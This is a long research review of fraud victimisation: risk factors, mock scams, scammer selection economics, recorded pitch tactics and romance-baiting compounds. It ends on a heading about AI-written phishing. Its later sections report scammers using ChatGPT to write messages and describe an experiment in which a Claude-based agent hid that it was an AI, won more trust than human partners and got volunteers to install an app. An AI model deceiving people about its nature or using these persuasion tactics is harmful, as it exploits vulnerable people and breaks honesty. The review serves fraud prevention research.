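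Losses varied much more by type of fraud. Of the young adults who reported encountering shopping fraud, 55% had lost money, compared with 42% for fake bills and 20% for investment fraud. The wording of the questions makes these figures less reliable. The questionnaire described shopping fraud as paying for something that never arrived or was not what the person ordered, yet 233 people said this had happened to them without losing money. Some may have received refunds, and others may have meant they spotted a fake shop before paying.

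In Japan, the stereotype is more accurate for what the police call special fraud, in which the scammer pretends to be a relative, an official or someone else the victim would trust. Yang and colleagues summarise a study by Ueno and colleagues that compared older victims with older non-victims. The victims were more likely to be women, to live alone and to go out rarely. They were also quicker to respond to callers and visitors, and overconfident about their ability to avoid fraud.

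Evidence about migrants is very thin. Oluwasanya (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, surveyed 31 professionals in Europe and North America, nearly all from Nigeria, whom the author reached through friends and colleagues. Nearly a quarter said that scammers using AI had targeted them in the past year. Oluwasanya reports that this was the strongest predictor of a person's score on a "vulnerability index", but the index includes whether scammers had recently targeted the person, so a strong association was guaranteed.

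The index also measures worry, confidence and checking habits, not whether anyone complied or lost money. Time spent abroad and sending money home had no significant effect on the score, but with about 30 people the study could have detected only a very large effect. Recently arrived migrants who speak little of the local language might respond quite differently from these well-established graduates, and the survey contains no evidence either way.

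### Labels that depend on the scam

Age and sex help predict who will lose money only when the type of scam is known. Americans in their 70s are more likely than younger people to be victims of tech support and prize scams, but less likely to be victims of online shopping fraud. Men are over-represented among victims of investment scams, and women among victims of lottery scams and Japanese special fraud. European men had about 20% higher odds than European women of reporting each of three types of fraud, a modest difference compared with the effect of shopping online.

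Education alone is even less useful. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes two analyses of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey. Victims had fewer years of education than other people in one analysis, of about 31,000 people, but more in the other, of 4,661. The survey asked about fraud in general, so each result is an average over an unknown mixture of scams, and a different mixture could reverse it. In studies that separate the types of scam, education seems to protect people from answering phishing messages but not from losing money on a tempting offer.

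Income should be considered separately from whether people could cope with a financial emergency. Higher earners have more to lose and may attract more investment offers, while people without savings may find a promise of quick money harder to refuse. The effect of financial fragility also depends on the scam. In the Better Business Bureau survey, financially fragile people were less likely to respond to threats. Someone without savings may have little reason to answer a caller who says their savings are in danger.

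## Which traits and circumstances raise the risk?

Age, sex and education are poor predictors of who will lose money, so researchers have also studied what people know about scams, how well they reason, how they feel and what has recently happened to them. Much of this evidence is weak because, in most studies, people answer questions about a past scam and about themselves in the same questionnaire, and someone who reports feeling lonely may not have felt lonely before the scam.

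The table ranks ten traits and circumstances by the strength of the evidence that they raise the risk. The order is a rough judgement, since the studies measure different outcomes. A low-ranked factor may still raise the risk, but there is little evidence that it does.

| Factor | Where it seems to act | How lasting it is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not knowing about the scam | Replying and paying | Until the person learns about it | Consistent across surveys and a mock scam |
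| 2. Low financial literacy | Paying | Changes slowly | Fairly consistent, but literate people may get more investment offers |
| 3. Emotional arousal | Paying | Minutes or hours | An experiment on buying intentions, plus victims' accounts |
| 4. Poor cognition (memory, attention, reasoning) | Replying and paying, perhaps in opposite directions | Usually changes slowly | Several studies with small or borderline effects |
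| 5. Financial strain | Paying, mainly when the scam promises money | Months or years | Surveys only, and fraud also causes it |
| 6. Loneliness | Exposure and replying, perhaps paying | Varies from weeks to decades | Many surveys for, a mock scam against |
| 7. Nobody to consult | Paying | A circumstance that can change overnight | Mixed |
| 8. Recent stressful events | Exposure, perhaps paying | Months | One large survey |
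| 9. Impulsivity | Unclear | Stable trait | Mostly indirect |
| 10. Overconfidence | Paying | Fairly stable, but often limited to one subject | Interviews and a few survey results |

### A mock scam on people in their eighties

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these factors at once. The participants were 644 members of the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of older people around Chicago. On average they were 85.6 years old and had 16 years of education; 78% were women and 92% were White. They had already taken tests of memory and reasoning and answered questions about money, loneliness and trust.

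In late 2021 the researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, which supposedly looked after files that people needed for their state pension and health insurance. Without warning the participants beforehand, they posted two letters to each one, emailed the 223 who had given an email address, and had a live agent try to phone everyone twice. The message was always that someone had made a suspicious change to the person's file and that the agency needed to check it.

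In all, 186 people answered a call and another 17 rang the number in the letter, so 203 (31.5%) spoke to the agent. Yu and colleagues sorted everyone into three groups:

- **No engagement:** 441 people (68.5%) neither answered nor called.
- **Engagement:** 97 people (15.1%) spoke to the agent but voiced doubts and gave nothing away.
- **Conversion:** 106 people (16.4%) spoke to the agent without scepticism or gave information.

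About 12% of all participants gave away personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. People who called the agency themselves were especially trusting, and 12 of the 17 converted, compared with about half of those who answered a call.

The table compares the groups. The P value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were really alike. Researchers usually call a result significant when the P value is below .05.

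| | No engagement | Engagement | Conversion | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam awareness (lower score = more aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 | <.001 |
| Financial literacy (% correct) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 | .01 |
| Cognition (0 = about average) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 | .05 |
| Loneliness | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | .90 |
| Trust in others | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 | .36 |
| Depressive symptoms (median) | 1 | 1 | 1 | .97 |
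| Reported earlier fraud | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% | .30 |

The clearest difference was in scam awareness. Converters were less aware of scams than either of the other groups, even after the researchers excluded the 82 people with dementia. The differences in financial literacy and cognition were no longer significant after that exclusion.

Replying and complying need separate attention because people with dementia were less likely to speak to the agent but more likely to convert if they did. Of the 82 people with dementia, 19 (23%) spoke to the agent, compared with 33% of the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that some people with severe impairment cannot deal with any approach, honest or not. Of the 19 who spoke to the agent, 15 (79%) converted, compared with 49% of the others who spoke to the agent, though 19 people is a very small group. The overall conversion rate was 18% with dementia and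 16% without, so a study that recorded only the final outcome would have found almost no effect of dementia.

"Conversion" is a loose term here. It includes people who only confirmed truthfully that they had not changed their account, and about a quarter of the converters gave no personal information. Asking what the agency was counted as scepticism. The outcome is therefore closer to believing a caller than to losing money. Yu and colleagues expect real scammers to do better, because they impersonate agencies that exist and put people under pressure. But a real scammer would also have to obtain a payment, and some of these converters might have refused.

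### Knowing about scams and about money

Nobody could have heard of the Retirement Protection Task Force, so the Rush result concerns general awareness of scams. Knowledge of a specific scam also seems to help. In the Better Business Bureau survey, for all four types of scam, people who had heard of the scam were less likely to respond to it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who fell for a scam may be reluctant to admit they had heard of it. Still, the two studies have different flaws and both suggest that knowledge protects people, so knowledge ranks first.

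Financial literacy helped less consistently. In the Rush study, people who voiced doubts scored 7 percentage points higher than converters, but converters did not score clearly lower than people who never picked up the phone. This suggests financial literacy matters mainly once a conversation has begun.

### Age, memory and a month of fake emails

Rush participants who converted were no older than the rest (P = .65), but nearly everyone in that study was old. A University of Florida team studied a much wider range of ages. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team sent fake phishing emails to 182 adults aged 18 to 90, who thought they had joined a study of how well people understand themselves and others.

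Participants received two emails a day in their own inboxes for 30 days. Each email used their first name and linked to a page that asked for details such as a phone number. They got one point if they opened at least one email, another if they clicked at least one link and a third if they submitted any information.

Older people had higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for education, income and knowledge of computers. Each extra decade of age went with roughly 31% higher odds of a higher score. But the scoring is crude, because opening one email out of 60 is weak evidence of gullibility, and a person with a strict spam filter could score zero without having to make a decision.

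The researchers also tested participants for APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. None of the participants had the disease. Among the 46 carriers, the effect of age depended on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The researchers tested this by asking people to repeat numbers backwards. Older carriers with poor working memory were the most susceptible. The researchers found no such pattern among the 136 people without the variant.

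This result needs a larger study. The carriers' average age was only 42, so few of them can have been old. The researchers tested seven kinds of mental ability, and only working memory gave a significant result, though barely (P = .042). A laboratory task produced the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

In that task, participants rated 40 emails, half of them phishing, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". People who were better at telling the two kinds apart had lower scores in the month-long test, but the correlation was only −0.21. Performance in the laboratory therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in what people did at home.

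Differences in method may also explain some of the disagreement about age. According to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, earlier experiments that sent fake emails to unsuspecting people consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory studies gave mixed results. In one laboratory study, older people were better at labelling phishing emails. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, 2026) also describes the literature as mixed.

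*The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* compared 51 older adults who said they had been victims of fraud with 100 who said they had not. Victims had lower cognitive ability overall. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted others, and neither did the Rush groups, which doesn't fit the common belief that victims are simply too trusting.

### Does loneliness make people easier to scam?

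In surveys, lonely people usually report more fraud. This association appeared in the Better Business Bureau survey and in DeLiema and colleagues' survey of people who had paid mail scammers. In *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, Weissberger (2024) found that among 342 Israelis aged 60 or over, lonelier people also scored higher on a questionnaire about vulnerability to financial exploitation. But the Rush groups had almost identical loneliness scores.

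The **type of scam** may be part of the explanation, since a lonely person may welcome a romance scammer's attention but get nothing from a short call about a pension file. It can't be the whole explanation, because lonelier people in the Better Business Bureau survey were more likely to respond to threat scams and lose money to them, and the Rush call resembled a threat scam.

**The participants' age and surroundings.** Most Rush participants lived in retirement communities, subsidised housing or retirement homes, where many would have had company nearby. Weissberger's results fit this explanation. The link between loneliness and vulnerability was about half as strong among people who felt well supported as among those who didn't, and it was not significant in the oldest participants with strong support. However, the vulnerability questionnaire covers strained relationships as well as money,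 so lonely people could score higher without being easier to deceive.

With only about 100 people who voiced doubts and about 100 who converted, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in average loneliness of about a quarter of a point (scores ranged from 1 to 4.8), but they could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the two averages were so close that loneliness is unlikely to have had a large effect in this particular scam.

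The loose definition of conversion could have shrunk any difference between real victims and everyone else, if many of the people counted as converters would never have parted with money. But it should also have shrunk the difference in scam awareness, which was still visible.

**Loneliness as a result of fraud.** Victims may withdraw from friends out of shame, or fall out with relatives over the lost money. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, describes disruption to social life as a consequence of fraud. But there is also some evidence that loneliness comes first. Weissberger cites a study by Lim and colleagues in which loneliness and dissatisfaction with relationships predicted a rise in vulnerability scores over the next six months. The study did not measure actual fraud.

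**More contact with scammers.** Weissberger also cites Alves and Wilson, who found that lonelier fraud victims spoke to telemarketers more often each week and lost more money. Unlike a survey, a mock scam does not capture this difference in exposure.

Exposure and reverse causation probably account for much of the disagreement. Lonely people may also be more willing to report bad experiences, which would fit DeLiema and colleagues' finding that loneliness predicted reported fraud but not observed fraud. Loneliness could still make people easier to persuade in scams that build a relationship over weeks, which the Rush study did not test. Its result is evidence against a strong effect of loneliness in a single short call from a supposed official.

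### Feelings, money trouble and isolation

Some risk factors last for years, and others appear during the scam itself, so a usually cautious person can still be careless for a short time. *Mental States*, which analysed 18 interviews about scams, puts personality, experience and motives in the lasting group. It treats emotional upset and biased thinking as temporary conditions that fraudsters strengthen.

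The best evidence on emotion comes from a laboratory experiment reported in Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*. Researchers tried to make participants excited or angry, then showed them misleading advertisements. The participants were 71 people aged 65 to 85 and 68 aged 30 to 40. Among those who actually became excited or angry, both emotions raised the intention to buy, by about the same amount in both age groups. Older participants were more willing to buy than younger ones, whatever their emotional state. An intention to buy in a laboratory is much weaker evidence than a payment, but the researchers caused the emotions before showing the advertisements, so the emotions can't have been a result of the scam.

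Stressful events may matter too. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) describes a detailed AARP survey of 3,280 Americans, including 1,085 who had lost money to a scam. Victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other people. Victims also reported stronger emotions during the scam and less support from their families.

Some of those events may have followed the scam, since losing money can cause debt and family quarrels. Victims had also encountered 58% more scams, so exposure could explain part of the difference. For example, someone who has just lost a job may spend all day answering advertisements and unknown callers. This makes it hard to tell whether stress weakens people's judgement or exposes them to more scammers.

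Financial strain can work in the same two ways. Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, studied 405 Reddit posts by people seeking help with scams. They identified five feelings that scammers used to draw people in: fear, hope, trust, a wish to belong, and guilt or a desire to do good. People with money troubles or an insecure legal position were at greater risk from particular scams. As the title suggests, some people noticed something was wrong but carried on because they needed the money.

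These posts show how need can override suspicion, but not how often it does, because the sample included no one who ignored a scam and never wrote about it. The Rush study is also little help, because only 27 of its participants were financially fragile, far too few to compare the groups.

Chanenson and colleagues conclude that susceptibility is a changing state, not a fixed trait. That seems right for arousal and sudden hardship, but it fits less well with poor financial literacy or dementia, which make a person vulnerable even when they are calm and their circumstances are stable.

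The evidence conflicts on whether having someone to consult lowers the risk. In the Better Business Bureau survey, people who had nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money to threat and purchase scams, and the victims AARP studied felt less close to their families. But having company or advice didn't seem to protect the known victims of mail scams.

### Victims who thought hard about the offer

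The UK Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009) contains evidence that victims do think about the scams they fall for. The Office, then a consumer regulator, commissioned psychologists at the University of Exeter to interview victims, analyse scam letters, survey the public and run an experiment by post.

In the survey, victims reported putting more mental effort into scam offers than non-victims did. The psychologists found this in both samples, but the samples were small, with 103 and 116 usable questionnaires, and only about a tenth of the respondents in each were victims, fewer than 25 in total.

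The most likely explanation is that many non-victims throw a scam letter away at a glance, so they have nothing to think about. Effort would then be a result of taking the offer seriously, not necessarily a cause of vulnerability. Advice to think carefully may therefore come too late for people who have already decided that the offer deserves their attention.

Victims also often knew something about the subject of the scam. People who had played genuine lotteries or bought shares seemed more likely to fall for scams that imitated them, and fake racing tipsters aimed their letters at people who believed inside information could beat the bookmakers. The psychologists think this knowledge makes people overconfident. But their evidence came mainly from interviews with victims, so it can't show that knowledgeable people fall for these scams more often than others who receive the same letter. Gamblers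 may just receive more gambling offers. Knowing about a subject also doesn't mean knowing about its scams. A keen investor may know a great deal about shares but nothing about fake brokers.

Interviewees also gave two reasons for paying that have little to do with being fooled. Some suspected the offer was false but treated it as a bet, because the stake was small and the prize was enormous. Others hid their decision from their families, apparently because they feared being told it was foolish.

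The psychologists posted 10,000 imitation prize draws. Half the packs opened with a letter explaining the research, and the other half opened with the prize draw. People who read the letter first said they would be more likely to respond if the prize was larger. Among people who saw the prize draw first, the size of the prize made no overall difference. People may therefore be poor judges of what would sway them, although fewer than 10% of recipients returned a questionnaire.

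In both versions of the Exeter experiment, people who had responded to a scam before expressed more interest in responding again. The psychologists concluded that between 10% and 20% of the population may be unusually easy to persuade. The Rush results don't support this. Of the 19 people who spoke to the agent and had reported earlier fraud, 12 voiced doubts and only 7 converted. That is a very small sample, and some of those people may have learned from the experience. But the Exeter experiment relied on self-reports for both past responses and current interest, and people willing to admit a past mistake may also be more willing to admit that they are tempted.

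### What questionnaires and reviews can explain

If a short questionnaire could identify future victims, researchers would not need to measure each factor separately. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale, which has six questions about people's finances and related worries. They compared the answers that 304 members of the Health and Retirement Study gave in 2018 with who reported fraud in 2022. Because the questionnaire came first, the fraud could not have influenced the answers.

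Each extra point on the scale, which runs from 6 to 18, was associated with 62% higher odds of later becoming a fraud victim. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict who became a victim. A randomly chosen future victim would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That is useful for comparing groups but poor for identifying individuals. Of the 96 people with the highest scores, 12 later reported fraud and 84 did not. Another 7 victims had low or medium scores. With only 19 victims, the strength of the link is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 115% higher odds). Some people may also have counted failed attempts as fraud.

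Personality explains less of the risk than might be expected. According to the review *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, people with low self-control may be more vulnerable because they pursue what they want without protecting themselves. *Romance Scams* describes romance scam victims as often impulsive, middle-aged and well educated. But in the Rush study, the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they preferred money now over more money later (P = .08 for small sums and .11 for large ones).

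Findings on conscientiousness are just as unsettled. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* found that victims were less conscientious. The review of internet fraud found no clear link, and suggests that conscientious people could even be at greater risk from phishing because they check their email regularly.

Even a long list of factors leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. All the characteristics in DeLiema and colleagues' survey of known victims, including loneliness, lottery buying and financial fragility, together accounted for 23% of the variation in reported incidents. Some of the rest is measurement error and luck, but some must come from the scam, such as how convincing the caller was and whether the call came at a bad moment. Studies of victims rarely record these details. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*,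 a 2026 study of defrauded students in China, measured gullibility, control of emotions and critical thinking in detail, but acknowledges that it offered only a limited analysis of the situations in which the students were deceived.

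## How do scammers choose and persuade people, and can AI do it?

Scam victims differ from other people partly because scammers choose them. A scammer who has to talk to each target for weeks can't do that with everyone who replies, so he drops those who seem unlikely to pay. A trait can therefore be common among victims because it makes people easier to persuade or because scammers look for it. Studies of victims can't easily separate these explanations, but evidence from the scammers' side can help.

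### Selection in romance-baiting scams

The most detailed evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting. In this scam, someone befriends or courts a victim by text message and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 the team interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups house their workers. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

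Insiders described three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. During contact, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, or approach people through fake dating and social media profiles. Trust-building takes weeks or months. A worker chats to the target every day, tells an invented life story and gradually comes across as a successful investor. Senior staff then take over for extraction. They persuade the target to invest through a website that displays false profits, press for larger sums, and invent fees or technical faults when the target tries to withdraw money.

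In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contacting targets and gaining their trust. These conversations take so much labour that workers keep checking whether each target is worth the effort. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or fail to form an emotional bond. They prefer people who seem well off, lonely, responsive and trusting. A Malaysian trafficking survivor described having to find out each person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue.

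Training documents contain similar instructions. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analysed 26 scam manuals from public Telegram channels. Nearly all the manuals that covered the whole scam required workers to collect five details about each target: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. Most of these are clues to wealth. Workers also mention investing early to see whether the target is interested.

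Both sources have gaps. Gressel and colleagues found insiders partly through charities and survivor networks, so their sample may include too few people who chose the work. The manuals show what managers want workers to do, which may differ from what workers actually do. Nobody knows who wrote the manuals or how widely they circulated. Neither source shows how many people scammers drop at each stage.

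An invented example shows how much this selection could distort data on victims. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a scammer, and 200 of them are lonely. He keeps talking to half of the lonely people and a tenth of the rest, which gives him 100 lonely targets and 80 others. If 10% of each group pay, he has 10 lonely victims and 8 others. Lonely people who reply are then five times as likely to lose money as the others who reply (5% against 1%), even though loneliness makes no difference to whether a target pays.

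Scammers' preference for lonely targets could be another reason why lonely people report more fraud in surveys but were no easier to deceive in the Rush mock scam, where everyone received the same approach. Scammers may still be right to prefer them, since scam workers have quotas to meet and would presumably lose interest in lonely people who never paid. But scammers rarely find out whether the people they dropped would have paid, so a mistaken belief about who makes a good target could last a long time.

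### Why an unlikely story can be profitable

Some scammers tell an implausible story to screen out people who are unlikely to pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, considers the well-known emails that offer a share of a West African fortune. Most people find the story ridiculous, and a more believable one would surely get more replies. Herley argues that the scammer doesn't want more replies, because the email costs almost nothing to send but each reply leads to a long exchange. Most of that work is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying, and a ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later.

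Herley's model treats the scammer's problem as one of classification. A target is "viable" if pursuing them yields a profit, and everyone else yields nothing. The model uses five quantities:

- *d* is the share of the population who are viable.
- *G* is the net gain from pursuing a viable person.
- *C* is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays.
- *t* is the share of viable people whom the scammer pursues.
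- *f* is the share of all other people whom the scammer pursues.

The expected profit per person in the population is then

profit = *d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*.

If a scammer pursues everyone, *t* and *f* both equal 1, and the scam is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). For example, if 1 person in 100 is viable, the gain from each success must be more than 99 times the cost of each failure. When viable people are too rare for this to be profitable, the scammer has to reduce *f* without reducing *t* too much.

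The figures below are invented. A scammer emails 100,000 people, of whom 100 are viable. Each viable person who replies brings in $2,000, and each of the others who replies wastes $20 of a worker's time.

| | Plausible email | Far-fetched email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 80 | 40 |
| Other people who reply | 9,990 | 100 |
| Gain | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Wasted labour | $199,800 | $2,000 |
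| Profit | −$39,800 | $78,000 |

The far-fetched email loses half of the potential victims but turns a loss into a profit.

This argument is theoretical. Herley did not test it by asking scammers why they write as they do, and some may mention Nigeria for other reasons, such as living there. Romance-baiting, by contrast, begins with a believable message, and workers sort the targets later, in conversation. Still, both methods solve the same problem. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who target the general public need either costs that stay manageable as they reach more people or an efficient way to find the people worth pursuing.

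AI could lower those costs. Suppose a language model handles the unproductive replies in the example above for 10 cents each instead of $20. The plausible email now makes about $159,000 and the far-fetched one about $80,000. The scammer no longer has a reason to put people off, and switching to the plausible email doubles his victims from 40 to 80.

Herley's 2012 paper predates today's chatbots but covers attacks that cost nothing, which are profitable as long as there are any viable victims. Cheap AI labour could therefore change who loses money as well as how many people do. Scammers might pursue people they now drop for replying slowly or asking awkward questions, and data on past victims would include few such people.

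### What scammers say on the phone

Recordings are a more reliable guide to scammers' tactics than victims' memories. In *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, Shadel and Pak (2007) analysed 128 of the sales calls that six American law enforcement offices taped between 1995 and 2003. Investigators had taken over the phone lines of people who had repeatedly lost money to fraud, posed as them and recorded the pitches. Shadel and Pak counted 1,112 uses of 13 tactics, an average of almost nine per call.

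The most common tactic was phantom fixation, which means tempting someone with a large prize or profit they will never receive. Callers used it 249 times (22%). Scarcity came next, with 168 uses (15%). It includes deadlines and threats to give the prize to somebody else, so it covers much of what people usually mean by urgency. Callers boasted of their credentials 121 times (11%) and made a price look good 106 times (10%) by comparing it with something larger, such as a small fee with a huge prize.

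The mixture varied a great deal between scams. In the table, "control" means controlling the conversation by limiting the target's choices or information.

| Type of scam | Calls | Tactics per call | Most common tactics (share of all tactics used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced coins | 20 | 13.9 | Friendship (17%), scarcity (17%) |
| Investments | 20 | 13.1 | Credentials (26%), phantom profit (19%) |
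| Sweepstakes | 20 | 9.3 | Phantom prize (32%), scarcity (16%) |
| Travel | 13 | 7.8 | Phantom holiday (33%), scarcity (23%) |
| Lotteries | 20 | 6.3 | Phantom prize (31%), scarcity (17%) |
| Credit card or identity protection | 15 | 5.6 | Fear (45%), control (13%) |
| Recovery of earlier losses | 20 | 3.8 | Phantom refund (29%), scarcity and control (14% each) |

Authority seems surprisingly rare, with 25 uses (2%), partly because Shadel and Pak counted callers who posed as officials and gave orders separately from those who boasted of credentials. They counted demands for secrecy as a form of control, such as one caller's claim that the target was under oath not to discuss the case with anybody.

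Shadel and Pak conclude that scammers adapt the pitch to the target's psychological profile. In 52 places, callers asked about the target's finances, interests or experience to tailor what they said next. A language model would be well suited to this, since it can rewrite a message for each recipient at little extra cost.

These counts show what scammers tried, but not what worked, since the person on the line was an investigator who was never going to pay. Honest salespeople use many of the same tactics. The callers also thought they were talking to someone who had already lost money to fraud, so they may have used a different approach with new targets.

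A survey in the same work compared 125 known investment fraud victims with 258 non-victims and found that the victims were less able to recognise typical lines from a fraudulent pitch. This fits the earlier evidence that knowing about scams helps protect people, and suggests that knowing the tactics may help too. But the survey took place after the fraud, so it can't show whether recognising those lines would have made the victims safer.

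### What victims describe

Many scams last for weeks, so the Reddit posts that Chanenson and colleagues studied cover more of a scam than a recorded call, which lasts minutes. Many of the writers were still being scammed when they posted. The researchers sorted the posts into 12 types of scam and counted them by the main feeling that each type exploited: hope in 153 posts, fear in 92, guilt or a wish to do good in 91, and trust in 69. They treated a wish to belong as an additional motive in romance, charity and investment scams. These counts don't measure how often scammers exploit each feeling, because the researchers deliberately picked a similar number of posts for most types of scam.

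The posts are more useful for showing how the pressure works. Scammers who made threats sent message after message demanding immediate payment. One victim, who had studied cybersecurity, blamed urgency and fear, not a lack of technical knowledge. Some people who received demands for debts they didn't owe also struggled to get an answer when they tried to check with banks, credit bureaus or government offices. That difficulty makes it hard to follow advice to verify a claim before paying.

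Isolation was clearest in romance scams. In 51% of the posts about them, the target refused to accept that it was a scam, and a worried relative or friend had usually written the post. Intervening could make matters worse. One woman stopped speaking for days to a relative who had raised the subject. The share of all romance scam victims who are in denial may be lower than 51%, because families have less reason to ask strangers for help when the victim accepts the truth.

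Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they created some of this isolation on purpose. Workers persuade targets to move from a dating app to a private messaging app, and sometimes to delete the dating app as proof of commitment. The stated reason is privacy or romance, but the move also takes the conversation away from the dating company's fraud checks.

Small early wins may be the hardest tactic to resist. Before asking for large sums, the scammers often let a victim make a modest profit and withdraw real money. A cautious person might well test an investment this way, by putting in a little and trying to get it back. The victim's reasoning is sound but relies on false evidence. In DeepMind's terms this is deception, and a manipulation test that covered only pressure or emotional appeals would miss it.

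Doubts don't always end the conversation. One victim told the scammer that investing seemed risky and refused for a long time. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for causing any discomfort, and the victim eventually gave in. Workers may drop most people who keep doubting but persist with those who have enough money.

### How much of the work does AI already do?

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI in more detail. All 34 people interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers mainly used it to translate and polish messages and to draft replies from the chat history, so they could talk to victims in languages they didn't speak. Fewer than 35% of interviewees described attempts to automate more of the process, such as using a model to help one worker hold several conversations at once.

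Nobody reported an AI that handled all of the trust-building or ran a scam from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than a model. Gressel and colleagues expected this to change as model prices fell and police raids made large compounds riskier to run. They thought humans would probably keep doing the extraction for longer, because it is short and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The interviews ended in 2025, so they probably understate what scammers do with AI now.

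### A week of texting a person and an AI

The same team ran an experiment to find out whether an AI could build trust by itself. They recruited 36 volunteers through the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 joined the main study, but 10 of these dropped out, leaving 22 people (14 women and 8 men). They came from 12 countries and were aged 18 to over 65. Most had a bachelor's or master's degree.

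The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They didn't know that one partner was an AI. All the conversations were friendly, not romantic, and nobody could make calls or send pictures.

The human and AI partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and real conversations with victims. The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training before chatting as part of their normal working day. The AI partner relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Additional software made its timing and style resemble a person's.

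On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a scammer's request to join a fake investment platform. The volunteers then rated both partners before learning that one was an AI.

| Outcome | Result | P |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI | .007 |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI | .004 |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the AI | .020 |
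| Belief that the partner is reliable | Higher for the AI, but not significant | .076 |
| Trust in the online conversation | Higher for the AI, but not significant | .085 |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the person | None given |

The trust result is fairly convincing for such a small study because every volunteer rated both partners, so differences between trusting and suspicious people can't explain it. The AI's advantage was clearest for emotional trust. Volunteers described the AI as attentive and positive, and one called the experience "almost addictive".

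Attention may explain much of the difference. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which could answer at any time of day and checked in after a long silence. The human partners chatted as part of their job, and some may have found it a chore. An equally attentive human might have earned as much trust. The reason hardly matters to a scammer, because an AI, unlike a human worker, can give this much attention to thousands of people at once.

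The app result is much weaker. The percentages imply that about 10 of the 22 volunteers installed the AI's app and 4 installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no P value. McNemar's exact test, the usual one for paired results, gives P = .03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If even one did not, P rises to .07 or more, above the usual threshold of .05.

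The two partners also recommended different apps. The person suggested a puzzle game and the AI suggested a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful. The AI had also prepared volunteers for its recommendation by mentioning two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app. To separate the partner's influence from the app's appeal, the researchers would have had to swap the apps for half of the volunteers.

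Both rates may overstate how readily people comply with strangers. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a volunteer could reasonably have seen installing the app as one more task in a university study. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. Gressel and colleagues argue instead that their volunteers probably knew more about technology than typical targets and were therefore harder to deceive. That is possible, but the surveys of victims give little reason to think that education protects people from a tempting offer.

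Ten people also dropped out, citing a lack of time or interest, so the volunteers who finished may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats most. Counting everyone who left as a refusal would lower the installation rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the person. The volunteers had also promised to chat every day, so the study skipped the point at which most targets of a real scam ignore the message.

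The experiment compared the AI with university staff who had six hours of training, not with real scammers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that six hours is very little compared with months of practice under threat of punishment. The AI earned more trust than the staff did, but an experienced scammer might have done better than both.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because most people who had felt suspicious during the week had decided that the partner was human. But the volunteers answered only after hearing that an AI was involved, so nobody can tell how many had already suspected it. If many had, the result would be more worrying in one respect, because they would have trusted a partner they suspected was an AI.

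Newer models have since replaced both models used in the experiment. They may well be better at holding a long conversation, but this study can't show how much more trust they would earn, or whether that extra trust would lead more people to comply.

### AI-written phishing emails

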